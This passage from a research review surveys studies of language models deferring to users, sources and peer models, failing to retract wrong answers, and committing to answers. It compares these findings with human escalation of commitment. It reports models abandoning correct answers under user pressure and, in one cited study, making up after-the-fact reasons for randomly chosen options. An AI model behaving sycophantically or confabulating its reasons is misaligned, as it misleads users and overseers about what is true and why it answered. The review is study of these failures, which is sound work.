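Attributing the rival answer to a third party removes deference to the user, but the model may defer to the third party instead. Kumar (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, added a note in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer. This note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models. Kumar also found an internal direction in three families of open models that affects how they respond to sources. Removing it lowered compliance with the source by 65 to 80 percentage points, while removing the direction for the user or the assistant had much smaller effects. Deference to sources and agreement with users therefore appear to be at least partly separate inside these models.

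Models' willingness to adopt other participants' answers also depends on how those participants are labelled. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time when the participants had no label, 17.4% when they were labelled as AI assistants like the model, and 11.8% when they were labelled as human. The difference between the human and unlabelled conditions was not significant. Meaningless labels also had an effect. Models assigned to "Group Blue" adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when it came from their own group and 4.2% of the time when it came from "Group Green". Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

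Wang and Koch compared "your previous answer" with "another AI assistant's previous answer". If a model gives extra weight to other AI systems, this comparison would make the effect of "your previous answer" look smaller than it is.

### Contradictory statements with no right answer

A model may also side with the user because the user's answer is more plausible. *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (Pan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using questions that have no right answer. In one conversation, the user says that the chair is green and the assistant says that it is yellow. They then disagree about a plate, and the user asks what colour the chair is. In a second set of conversations, the statements assign numbers to letters.

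The experimenters wrote the assistant's statements as well as the user's, so the model's "own" claims are text that it never generated. In half of the conversations the user made the last statement about the item in question, and in the other half the assistant did. A model that always repeats the latest statement therefore sides with each equally often. The bias score is

$$\text{user-assistant bias} = \frac{N_{\text{user}} - N_{\text{assistant}}}{N_{\text{user}} + N_{\text{assistant}}}$$

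where the two counts are the answers that match the user's and the assistant's statements. It runs from −1 (always the assistant's) to +1 (always the user's), and leaves out replies that match neither. GPT-4o gave the user's colour 93.0% of the time and the assistant's 6.8%, which gives 0.862/0.998, or +0.86.

Pan and colleagues tested 26 commercial and 26 open-weight models. The scores below follow from the shares they report.

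| Model | Numbers | Colours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.70 | +0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.63 | +0.86 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.25 | +0.19 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +0.36 | +0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.03 | −0.12 |
| GPT-5 | −0.12 | +0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.09 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | −0.12 | +0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | +0.53 | +0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning | +0.08 | +0.26 |
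| Qwen2.5 32B, base | +0.17 | +0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | +0.32 | +0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on reasoning | −0.03 | +0.51 |

Most Claude 3 models and several of OpenAI's models favoured the user, while the models from DeepSeek, Google and xAI were closer to balance. (The paper's text lists GPT-4.1 with GPT-4o near +0.8, but in its figures the model near that value appears to be GPT-4.1 mini.) Pan and colleagues average the two sets and describe GPT-5, the newest model in the study (August 2025), as having little or no bias, but it followed the user strongly on colours and leaned slightly towards the assistant on numbers.

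Pan and colleagues found that, among the open models, base models were close to neutral, instruction-tuned models favoured the user, and reasoning models had only a weak bias. The Llama rows fit this description well, but the Qwen base model already leaned towards the user, and the Qwen reasoning model favoured the user's colours as much as the instruction-tuned one did.

A model can score near zero by choosing the most recent value rather than by weighing the two speakers equally. QwQ-32B and a small DeepSeek model avoided the bias mainly in this way. The experimenters read 100 reasoning traces from each model. They found that QwQ settled on the most recent value, whoever had stated it, in 88 traces, and the DeepSeek model did so in 65. The models rarely appealed explicitly to a speaker's role. QwQ favoured the assistant twice and the user never, and the DeepSeek model favoured the assistant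 seven times and the user nine times.

It is also debatable whether models are wrong to give more weight to the user's statements when no other evidence favours either side, as many did in the experiment. Pan and colleagues treat the two speakers as equally informed, but in an ordinary chat, a user who writes "the chair is green" is usually setting the terms of a task, and an assistant that replies "the chair is yellow" has made an error. A model trained on such chats could reasonably give the user's statement priority.

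### Which kinds of training shift the balance

To look for causes of the bias towards the user, Pan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B further on several public datasets. Two of these contain pairs of answers that people or other models had ranked. On those two, they used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. This increased the bias in both models. Training on worked solutions and reasoning traces reduced it. A dataset designed to reduce sycophancy had only a marginal effect.

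The models learned from the reasoning data by imitating it, but they learned from the preference data by a different method. The comparison therefore can't show whether the content of the preference data or the training method was responsible.

The same method can shift the models' bias towards either the assistant or the user, depending on whose number or colour is the preferred answer in each pair. Training on numbers also changed the models' choices on colours. The shift carried over to 1,848 philosophical debates and 1,500 debates about facts and policy, while scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following barely changed. Developers can therefore adjust fairly easily how much weight a model gives to its own side of a conversation.

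Preference data can increase deference in such an experiment without being its main source in released models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy on three benchmarks after each stage of training in three open model families. After training on example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

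Two further studies disagree about whether models already give in before post-training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, examined 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Base models mostly kept a right answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Every post-trained version gave up more of its right answers than its base model did. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 30 open models through 741 stages of training and found that they usually gave in even before post-training. Between the base model and the released one, the effect of an opposing opinion typically rose or fell by about 11 percentage points, depending on the model.

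The difference may come from the answers the models defended. Yao and colleagues used exam questions that the model had answered correctly, while Huang and Cai planted both possible verdicts on moral stories. A base model may be less likely to keep a planted verdict, particularly one it would not have given.

### Debates between copies of the same model

Models also yield to other models. In a multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran debates between five copies of one model. Each copy saw its own previous answer and one peer's. Because the copies are identical, neither answer comes from a better source.

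They describe a copy's belief as an amount of support for each possible answer. The probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. After a round of debate, the support becomes

$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha_{\text{old}} + w_{\text{self}}\,e_{\text{self}} + w_{\text{peer}}\,e_{\text{peer}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the list of support values, and each $e$ is a list with a 1 for the answer that the copy or its peer gave and a 0 for every other answer. The weights $w_{\text{self}}$ and $w_{\text{peer}}$ set how much support the copy's own answer and its peer's answer add.

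Suppose a copy has 3 units of support for Canberra and 2 for Sydney, so it answers Canberra 60% of the time. It has answered Canberra, and its peer has answered Sydney. If its own answer has a weight of 1 and the peer's has a weight of 3, the support becomes 4 for Canberra and 5 for Sydney, and the copy answers Sydney 56% of the time. If each answer had a weight of 2, the support would be 5 for Canberra and 4 for Sydney, and the copy would answer Sydney 44% of the time.

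Choi and colleagues look at cases where the copy and its peer disagree. They measure how often the copy then adopts the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it repeats its own (obstinacy). In their model, the difference between the two rates is

$$\Delta = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{self}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{self}})}{\text{total support after the update}}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{peer}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{self}}$ are the support for the two answers before the update. The first bracket reflects what the copy already believed, and the second reflects whose answer it was. In the example, $\Delta$ is (−1 + 2)/9, or about +0.11. With equal weights it is −1/9, or about −0.11. The identity bias coefficient is the gap between these values, here 2/9 or about 0.22. A positive coefficient means that the labels favour the peer, and a negative one means that they favour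 the copy's own answer.

### Removing the names from the answers

Choi and colleagues repeated the debates with anonymous answers to estimate the coefficient, so the prompt no longer showed which answer was the copy's own. They tested five models on four sets of questions, and the table shows four of the twenty combinations.

| Model and questions | Named: adopts peer's | Named: repeats own | Anonymous: adopts peer's | Anonymous: repeats own | Coefficient |
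|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, medicine | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% | +0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% | +0.31 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medicine | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B, school mathematics | 23.3% | 53.5% | 30.2% | 45.9% | −0.15 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations, so the labels usually moved the copies towards the peer's answer. Both exceptions involved Mistral 7B, and in one the coefficient was close to zero.

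When two identical copies of a model produce the answers and nothing marks which is whose, a copy can't systematically favour its own answer or the other's, so the two anonymous rates should be equal apart from chance. The balance in the anonymous debates is therefore not in itself evidence of better reasoning. For Llama on medicine, the two rates differ by 16 percentage points, which suggests that the measurements are noisy. Nine of the twenty coefficients are smaller than that difference.

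The larger coefficients are harder to attribute to noise, but the two versions differed in more than the names. In the named version, the copy's own answer always came first, after the words "This was your most recent opinion". The peer's answer followed, under a heading with an instruction to base the response on other agents' opinions. The anonymous version listed both answers in random order under that same heading. Pan and colleagues found that nearly all their models favoured the most recent statement, so the peer's answer may have had more influence because it came last, as well as because of its label. Keeping the labels while randomising the order would separate the effect of the label from the effect of position.

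Whatever the cause, the anonymous format helped models keep right answers. For Qwen2.5 32B on medicine, the rate at which a wrong peer overturned a right answer fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which a right peer corrected a wrong one fell by only 14.9%. Overall accuracy hardly changed across the models that Choi and colleagues compared. Their theory predicts this, because a peer that is a copy of the same model is on average no more likely to be right, so shifting weight between the two answers adds no information.

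Labels might be useful if they identified a real expert. In one test, Choi and colleagues gave the copies different personas. The copies adopted a "doctor's" answers less often than a general "assistant's" (52% against 64%), even on medical questions. The two personas were about equally accurate, so the "doctor" had little extra expertise.

### How a confident model can still give in

These results seem to contradict the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, in which models were more confident in an answer from their own turn. But that experiment asked the model to rate a single, undisputed answer, which it could rate highly without rejecting anyone else's. In the experiments by Pan and by Choi, the model has to choose between two competing answers. The user's text also meant something different, because the rating prompt never stated that the user believed the answer, whereas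 a user who contradicts the assistant clearly believes their own.

Yao and colleagues provide a way to describe both findings together. They measure how far the model's answer A is ahead of a rival answer B as the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\text{lead} = \log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$$

The push is the amount by which a user's claim that B is right reduces the lead. The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model gives A 60% and B 30%, a lead of about 0.7, and the user's claim has a push of 0.5. The model keeps A. After post-training, it gives A 90% and B 5%, a lead of about 2.9, but the user's claim now has a push of 4. The model switches to B even though it has become much more confident in A.

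In the models tested, post-training made the top-ranked answer's typical lead over the second-ranked answer 2 to 20 times as large. When the sentence "I think the answer is B" came before the question and B was wrong, post-trained models chose B on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly. When the user sent the same sentence after the model had answered, they switched to B on 61% to 100%. In several models, the size of the lead made little difference. Qwen2.5, however, gave up only about a quarter of its most firmly held answers.

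The models were easier to sway once their own answers were in the conversation, so any tendency to defend those answers was weaker than the effect of the user's disagreement. Deference may not fully explain that effect, because the user's claim was then also the last thing the models read, and it came across as a correction. These models also had to answer with a single letter, so they had no chance to reason about the objection.

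Kumaran and colleagues found the same combination when the objection came from an adviser instead of a user. Showing the model its own answer raised its confidence, but it still gave opposing advice too much weight. A model's high confidence in an answer shown as its own is therefore a poor guide to whether it will defend that answer. To compare the two directly, an experimenter would have to collect ratings of undisputed answers and choices between conflicting ones on the same questions, crediting each answer in turn to the model, the user and a third party.

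## Belief in the answer or commitment to it

A model might keep a wrong answer because it rates the answer as correct at that moment, in which case ownership would play no direct part. Testing this requires wrong answers that the model itself gave, evidence that it has the facts to reject them, and a measure of how it rates them as it writes. Yang and Jia (2025) combine all three in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*

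### Wrong answers that the model can identify

They used two kinds of question that models often get wrong. One asks for a person who meets two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City. The other names a little-known parent and asks for the famous child, as in "Name a child of Joe Jackson".

If a model named Hillary Clinton as the politician, for example, the researchers asked it in separate requests where she was born and what her profession was. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies conflicted with the original question. They then put the answer back in the assistant turn and let the model continue. They counted a retraction whenever the model immediately acknowledged that the answer was wrong, even if it didn't go on to give a right one.

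| Model | Wrong answers retracted, two conditions | Wrong answers retracted, famous children |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.2% | 2.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 13.2% | 1.5% |

The models seldom retracted their answers, but between 77% and 99% of the answers they did retract were wrong, depending on the model and the questions.

These low rates do not hold for every model or wording. Llama 3.1 70B retracted 53.0% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions. The 8B version retracted 46.1% when the question began "Can you name" and 5.8% when it ended "Just name one", which encourages the model to give only a name. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which retract often.

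A model that ends its reply after the name has no chance to retract. Llama 3.1 8B stopped there in 74.1% of the two-condition cases. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name to make the model continue, it retracted 57.4% of its wrong answers instead of 25.8%. The extra word made no difference on the questions about famous children. Qwen almost never stopped after the name in the two-condition cases and still retracted only 11.2% of its wrong answers, so early stopping explains at most part of the failure to retract.

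### Reading a belief from internal activity

Yang and Jia looked for the rest of the explanation in the models' internal state. A linear probe is a simple formula that reads one property from the list of numbers that makes up this state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and usually converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(w \cdot h + b))}$$

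Here $h$ is the internal state just after the answer, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. A total of 2 gives a score of about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12.

The researchers set the weights using 2,400 trivia and science questions, half paired with right answers and half with wrong ones. A high score therefore means the model's state resembles its state after a right answer. None of this material was about retraction.

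They then applied the probe to the answers in the retraction test. The score predicted poorly whether an answer was right, but it predicted much better whether the model would retract it. The score was high after many wrong answers, even though the model had contradicted those answers when asked about the facts separately. Yang and Jia call the score the model's momentary belief and conclude that models fail to retract wrong answers because they "believe" them while writing.

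Two ordinary measures of uncertainty hardly predicted retraction. For Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.52, and the share of five samples that gave the same answer had one of 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Initial confidence did predict changes of mind in the latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, but there the model had to choose again between two options, whereas here it had to volunteer a correction. Matching answers on output probability therefore may not match them on the internal state that governs retraction.

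One of Yang and Jia's own results complicates the word "belief". They trained a different probe on Llama's right and wrong answers to the two-condition questions, and it told the two apart with 81.9% accuracy. So the internal state did contain information about the error, but not along the direction linked to retraction. The model may have registered the mistake in a form that had little effect on what it wrote next. (The second probe may have had some help, because the researchers took some of the right answers from the answer key, and those could differ from the model's own answers in other ways.)

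### What happens when the belief changes

Yang and Jia steered the models to test for a causal effect. They subtracted the average internal state after wrong trivia answers from the average after right ones, which gave a direction from "wrong" to "right". They then moved the state along this direction only at the last token of the answer.

Steering towards "wrong" made all three models retract more than 70% of answers, and steering towards "right" reduced retractions to almost none. On the two-condition questions, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 92.7% of its wrong answers when steered towards "wrong" and 0.7% when steered towards "right". But steering towards "wrong" also made it retract right answers, which were 48% of its retractions. The direction controls whether the model retracts an answer but does not help it identify which answers are wrong.

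Making the model write more explained only part of the effect. With "is" already added, steering towards "wrong" still raised Llama's retraction rate from 57.4% to 97.2%. The researchers traced this through attention, the mechanism by which each new token draws on earlier ones. Attention weights set how much the model draws from each earlier token, and values are the information it draws. An unsteered model retracted 97.8% of the wrong answers when the researchers copied in only the steered values, and 59.4% when they instead copied in the main changes in the attention weights. Steering seems to work mainly by changing how the model represents the answer, and much less by changing how closely the model attends to the answer.

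The same direction had some effect on school mathematics. Of 188 solutions in which Llama had made a mistake, steering towards "wrong" around the first mistake corrected the final answer in 37.8%. Steering towards "right" also corrected 17.6%, so nearly half of the improvement could have come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction.

The direction may partly promote words of denial. When the researchers steered Llama across more of its layers, it kept writing "nor" straight after the answer. They chose milder settings that left the text natural. The probe's success is harder to explain this way because it involved no steering.

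This is good evidence that something like a judgement of the content affects whether a model retracts. It does not rule out an effect of ownership, because the answer was always in the model's own turn, and that placement may help raise the belief score. This is plausible because the confidence ratings collected by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues were higher when the same answer appeared in the assistant turn than in the user's. Reading the probe after the same answer in a user's message would settle the question. If the score were lower there, ownership would be acting through belief, and the two explanations would be compatible.

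### Stated confidence and the decision to submit

A model can also be more committed to an answer than the answer's chance of being right justifies. Kumaran's 2026 experiment on reported confidence was designed to separate this commitment from belief in the answer. A model first chose one of several listed options. In a second request, it saw the question again with the line "Your previous answer" and rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a third request, which did not show that rating, it decided whether to submit the answer to a user or abstain.

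Kumaran compared the stated confidence with the token probability of the chosen option when the model answered, calibrated on separate questions. The table shows the AUROC of each measure for predicting whether the answer was right and whether the model would submit it, on short factual questions with four options. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 ran without reasoning.

| Model | Stated confidence: correctness | Stated confidence: decision | Token probability: correctness | Token probability: decision |
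|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it predicted the decision fairly well. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did in all four models. In Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, however, token probabilities also predicted the decision better than they predicted correctness, and in GPT-4o they predicted the decision better than stated confidence did. Across all 46 combinations of model, questions and wording, stated confidence predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

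This gap could arise simply because a model submits whenever its confidence passes some threshold. In that case, even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, it would predict the decision better than it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). So part of stated confidence reflects readiness to submit and carries no information about whether the answer is right.

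Four reasoning models showed the same gap in 15 of 16 combinations. The comparison with token probabilities is weaker for these models because their uncertainty is spread across long reasoning, and the probability of the final answer reflects little of it.

Kumaran also trained probes on the internal state of Gemma 4 31B. Just after the answer, before the model was asked to decide anything, the probes predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and the answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. At the end of the question, before any answer, the AUROC for the decision was only 0.68. Most of the signal for the decision therefore appears once there is an answer to submit.

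In the steering test, Kumaran took the internal direction that separates high from low stated confidence and removed whatever it shared with the direction for token probability. Steering the model towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often on 200 test questions. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions. Readiness to commit therefore seems to influence whether the model abstains, though steering along the part specific to token probability also changed that decision. The test covers only one model. In another, Gemma 3 27B, the two directions were too similar to separate.

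These results suggest that when a model gives a higher percentage to an answer because it appears in its own turn, the model may be more ready to stand by the answer without judging it more likely to be true. Kumaran's experiment can't confirm this, because it labelled every answer as the model's own. A test would need to credit some of the answers to another model and then compare both the confidence ratings and the decisions to submit.

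### Reasons for a choice made by chance

If a model commits to an answer, it can usually give reasons for it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) tested whether such reasons need to have existed before the choice. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The reply read only "DONE", so every run contained exactly the same text up to that point, and no run could hold a hidden choice that another lacked. When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread over all ten.

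In another version, Shkolnikov let random sampling pick an option and left it in the conversation. The models later preferred that option in about 99% of cases. When asked why they had chosen it, they made up a reason for whichever option the sampling had produced. As a control, Shkolnikov stated both a choice and a reason in advance ("You chose it because it is an even-numbered option"). The models repeated that reason, which shows they could report one when it was in the text.

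The 99% should not count as defending an answer, because the model was only asked which option it had chosen, the conversation contained that option, and nobody argued for a different one. The explanations matter more because they stay in the text and can support the answer later in a longer exchange. In Huang and Zhang's study of moral stories, models returned to their usual verdict less often when the planted verdict came with a rationale. A justification written after a random choice could have the same effect.

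The result also limits what we can learn by asking a model whether it is attached to an answer. When a model writes that it stands by its answer because it considered the matter carefully, it may have come up with that reason afterwards. The attribution experiments measure probabilities, ratings and changes of answer, and Yang and Jia's "belief" is a score calculated from internal activity. A person attached to an idea may feel reluctant to give it up, but none of these measures would detect such a feeling in a model, and all of them could show a bias without it.

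### The earlier answer as evidence

A third account is that the model treats its earlier answer as evidence, as it would an adviser's opinion. Whether this is reasonable depends on how much more likely the answer would be if it were true than if it were false. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{answer given} \mid \text{it is true})}{P(\text{answer given} \mid \text{it is false})}$$

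The model in the earlier example gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.4. If an independent adviser who is right 75% of the time names Sydney, the ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and the probability of Sydney rises to 0.82.

Now suppose the model itself sampled the answer from the same 60%. Given its stored information, the model outputs Sydney with probability 0.6 whether or not Sydney is right, because the sampling depends only on that information and not on the fact itself. The ratio of the two likelihoods is therefore 1, and the probability that Sydney is right should stay at 0.6.

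A general rule about rational belief leads to the same conclusion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the rule that nobody should be able to predict from a current belief which way the next piece of evidence will move it:

$$E[\,b_{\text{new}} - b_{\text{old}} \mid b_{\text{old}}\,] = 0$$

The independent adviser satisfies this rule. It will say Sydney with probability 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, which would raise the model's confidence in Sydney to 0.82, and Canberra with probability 0.45, which would lower it to 0.33. The model's average confidence after hearing the adviser is therefore 0.55 × 0.82 + 0.45 × 0.33 ≈ 0.60, the same as before. But a model that always gives its more likely answer is certain to say Sydney. If reading that answer raised its confidence to 0.82, the whole rise would be predictable before the model answered.

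He and colleagues turned the rule into a test by measuring whether a model's initial belief predicts how the belief then changes. The slope of that relationship should be zero, and a positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. They applied the test to models reasoning about forecasts, disputed opinions and the acceptance of academic papers. Another model rated the belief expressed at the start and end of each piece of reasoning. Positive slopes were widespread, and larger slopes went with lower accuracy where the true outcome was known.

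Double counting would produce that pattern, but so could other habits, such as starting with an overcautious statement and becoming firmer. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same score to searches in which models receive new data as they go, and reports no such entrenchment. The first update seems to have replaced most of the initial belief. Models may entrench more when they extend their own reasoning than when results arrive from outside, although no experiment has compared the two directly. Neither study changed who appeared to have written the earlier text.

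*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests how training could lead a model to count its own answer as evidence. Suppose an expert trader buys a stock on the basis of private information. The purchase is good evidence to an observer that the price will rise, and a model trained on records of such trades learns that purchases precede profits. When the model itself generates a purchase, it has no private information, but it still predicts a profit because the record looks the same. Similarly, people who write down an answer often know more than they put on the page, so in much human text a stated answer is evidence that the answer is correct. A model's own sampled answer looks the same when the model reads it back. The argument is theoretical, and by itself it implies that a model would trust any answer in the text, whoever gave it.

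### When the earlier answer does add information

Sometimes a model has good reason to trust its earlier answer. The calculation above assumes that the model had the same information both times. Suppose instead that it first answered after reading a document that is no longer in the conversation, and that it is right 90% of the time when it has the document. Without the document, the model now gives Sydney a probability of 0.6. If the errors it makes with the document are unrelated to what it knows now, an earlier answer of "Sydney" has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and the model's confidence in Sydney should rise to 0.93.

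The same applies to reasoning that the model can no longer see. In the latitude experiment, o1-preview reasoned before giving its first answer, but the second request included only the answer. Part of its strong tendency to keep visible answers may therefore have been sensible. This explanation doesn't apply to Gemma 3 12B, which gave a single letter without any working. Long calculations fall in between. Two attempts can go wrong in different places, so an earlier result adds some evidence even if the model had no other sources, though usually less than an independent model's result would.

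### What each account predicts

To compare the accounts, an experimenter would first ask the model each question with no earlier answer visible, and select answers to which it gives the same probability. The experimenter would then show each answer in the same position, credit it either to the model itself or to another model, and state the same accuracy for both models.

| Account | Prediction | Evidence so far |
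|---|---|---|
| Belief in the content | The author makes no difference | Fails as a full explanation: confidence in identical answers varied with the turn (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues), and seeing an answer had no detectable effect once it was credited to another model (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| Earlier answer as evidence | Both authors' answers gain equally, and gain more if the stated accuracy is higher | Untested with equal stated accuracy |
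| Readiness to commit | Stated confidence and the rate of submission are higher for the model's own answer, even if its estimate of correctness is not | Untested, since Kumaran labelled every answer as the model's own |
| Attachment | The model's own answer gains more at every level of accuracy | No clean test |

Two experiments come close to showing whether a model defends its answer because it has evidence for it or because it is attached to it. The attribution control by Kumaran and colleagues falls short because it left the other model's accuracy unknown. In the debates run by Choi and colleagues, the debaters were equally accurate copies of a model, and they usually moved towards the peer's answer, which is the opposite of what we would expect from attachment. But the order and wording of the prompt may have caused that.

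Varying the stated accuracy of the source would help most. Suppose a model starts with a confidence of 0.6 in an answer to a two-option question and treats any earlier answer as independent evidence, whoever gave it. If the earlier answer agrees, the model's confidence should end at 0.60 if the source is right 50% of the time, 0.82 if it is right 75% of the time, and 0.93 if it is right 90% of the time. A model committed to its own answers should end with higher confidence in them at each level. The 50% level is the clearest test because the earlier answer carries no information, so its value as evidence could not explain any gain in confidence for the model's own answer.

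## Comparison with escalation of commitment in people

The term escalation of commitment comes from psychological research on how people treat their own past choices. Some experiments on language models closely copy the designs used in that research. How far the comparison between people and models holds depends on what the original experiments measured.

### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play the role of a company's finance executive. Half read financial results for two divisions, consumer products and industrial products, and chose one to receive $10 million for research. They then learned how both divisions had done over the next five years and divided another $20 million between them. The other half made only the second decision, after reading that someone else had made the first. In each half, some students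 read that the chosen division had recovered, and others read that it had kept losing money.

Students who had picked a failing division themselves gave it about $13 million of the $20 million. In the other three conditions, students gave the originally chosen division an average of between about $8 million and $9.5 million.

The company had already spent the first $10 million in every condition, so past spending cannot explain the difference. Staw's result is about responsibility, while the sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of the money, time or effort already spent on it, no matter who decided to spend it. In ordinary life the two usually occur together, since people mostly spend on projects they chose.

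Staw explained the result as self-justification, drawing on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957). According to this theory, people feel discomfort when two of their beliefs conflict, and they reduce it by changing one of them. An executive may believe both "I am a good manager" and "I chose a division that is failing". Withdrawing the money would confirm the mistake, while investing more would leave a chance that the choice turns out to be right.

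The classic evidence for dissonance comes from Festinger and Carlsmith (1959). They had students do dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards, the students paid $1 rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. On Festinger's account, $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 reduced the conflict between what they had said and what they believed by changing their opinion of the tasks.

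Daryl Bem (1967) proposed an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. People may infer their attitudes from their behaviour, as an observer would, so a person who praised a task for only $1 concludes they must have liked it. This is similar to the idea that a model treats its earlier answer as evidence.

### Replications in people

A later replication casts doubt on this well-known finding. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment in Polish with 365 participants. People gave more money to divisions that had done well, and it made no detectable difference whether they had chosen the division themselves. In Staw's experiment, the students who made the first choice also briefly justified it in writing. Białek and colleagues left out this step because writing a justification also improves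 memory for the material. But if self-justification causes escalation, the step may have been an important cause of Staw's result.

Other replication attempts have had mixed results. FORRT's page *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, part of an online record of replications, lists this attempt as failed and another, from 2022, as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw's result in a preregistered experiment. A model that shows no escalation on this task therefore does not necessarily differ from people.

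Evidence for the sunk-cost effect is also mixed, partly because projects that have already cost a lot are often nearly finished, which is a good reason to continue. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) avoided that problem by having participants work to earn a lottery and then letting them exchange it for a better one. 23% kept the one they had earned. About a third of the effect came from the endowment effect, the tendency to value something more because one owns it. The experiment shows that people can hold on to something they have worked for even when they have no bad decision to justify.

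### Choices and arguments that people believe are their own

Most experiments on models measure whether the model keeps an answer, not whether it commits more resources to it. They are closer to research on human memory and reasoning than to research on escalation of commitment.

People tend to remember the option they chose as better than it was, a form of choice-supportive bias. Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory Attributions for Choices*, tested whether this depends on the choice itself or on what people believe they chose. Participants chose between pairs of options, each with good and bad features, and later tried to remember which features belonged to which option. Some received false reminders of their choices. Participants tended to credit good features to the option they believed they had chosen, even if they had rejected it.

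Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) ran the original experiment on choice blindness, the effect that Wu later tested in models. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and handed over the chosen photograph for the person to explain the choice. In 3 of 15 rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many justified a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature that only the rejected face had. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) found the same effect with opinions. After 160 people completed a survey on moral questions, the researchers secretly reversed two statements in each survey, and 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view.

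The people in these experiments had to rely on memory, whereas Wu's models could read their original choice. Wang and Koch's false labels are a closer comparison because the labels referred to an answer the model could not look up.

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) used a similar switch to study reasoning. Participants solved logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that other people had supposedly given for different answers, but one of these was actually their own. Among those who did not notice the switch, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written. They were more likely to reject it when it was invalid, so they judged more accurately when they believed it was someone else's.

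This is the human result that most resembles the findings on models. When Khullar and colleagues moved a model's code from the model's own turn to a new conversation, the model separated good patches from bad ones more accurately. Neither result requires a motive to protect oneself. Trouche and colleagues call the cause laziness, since people check their own reasons less carefully. A model might also check a text less carefully when it looks like the model's own finished work, though the cause could be how earlier turns are treated in its training data.

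### What the tests on models vary

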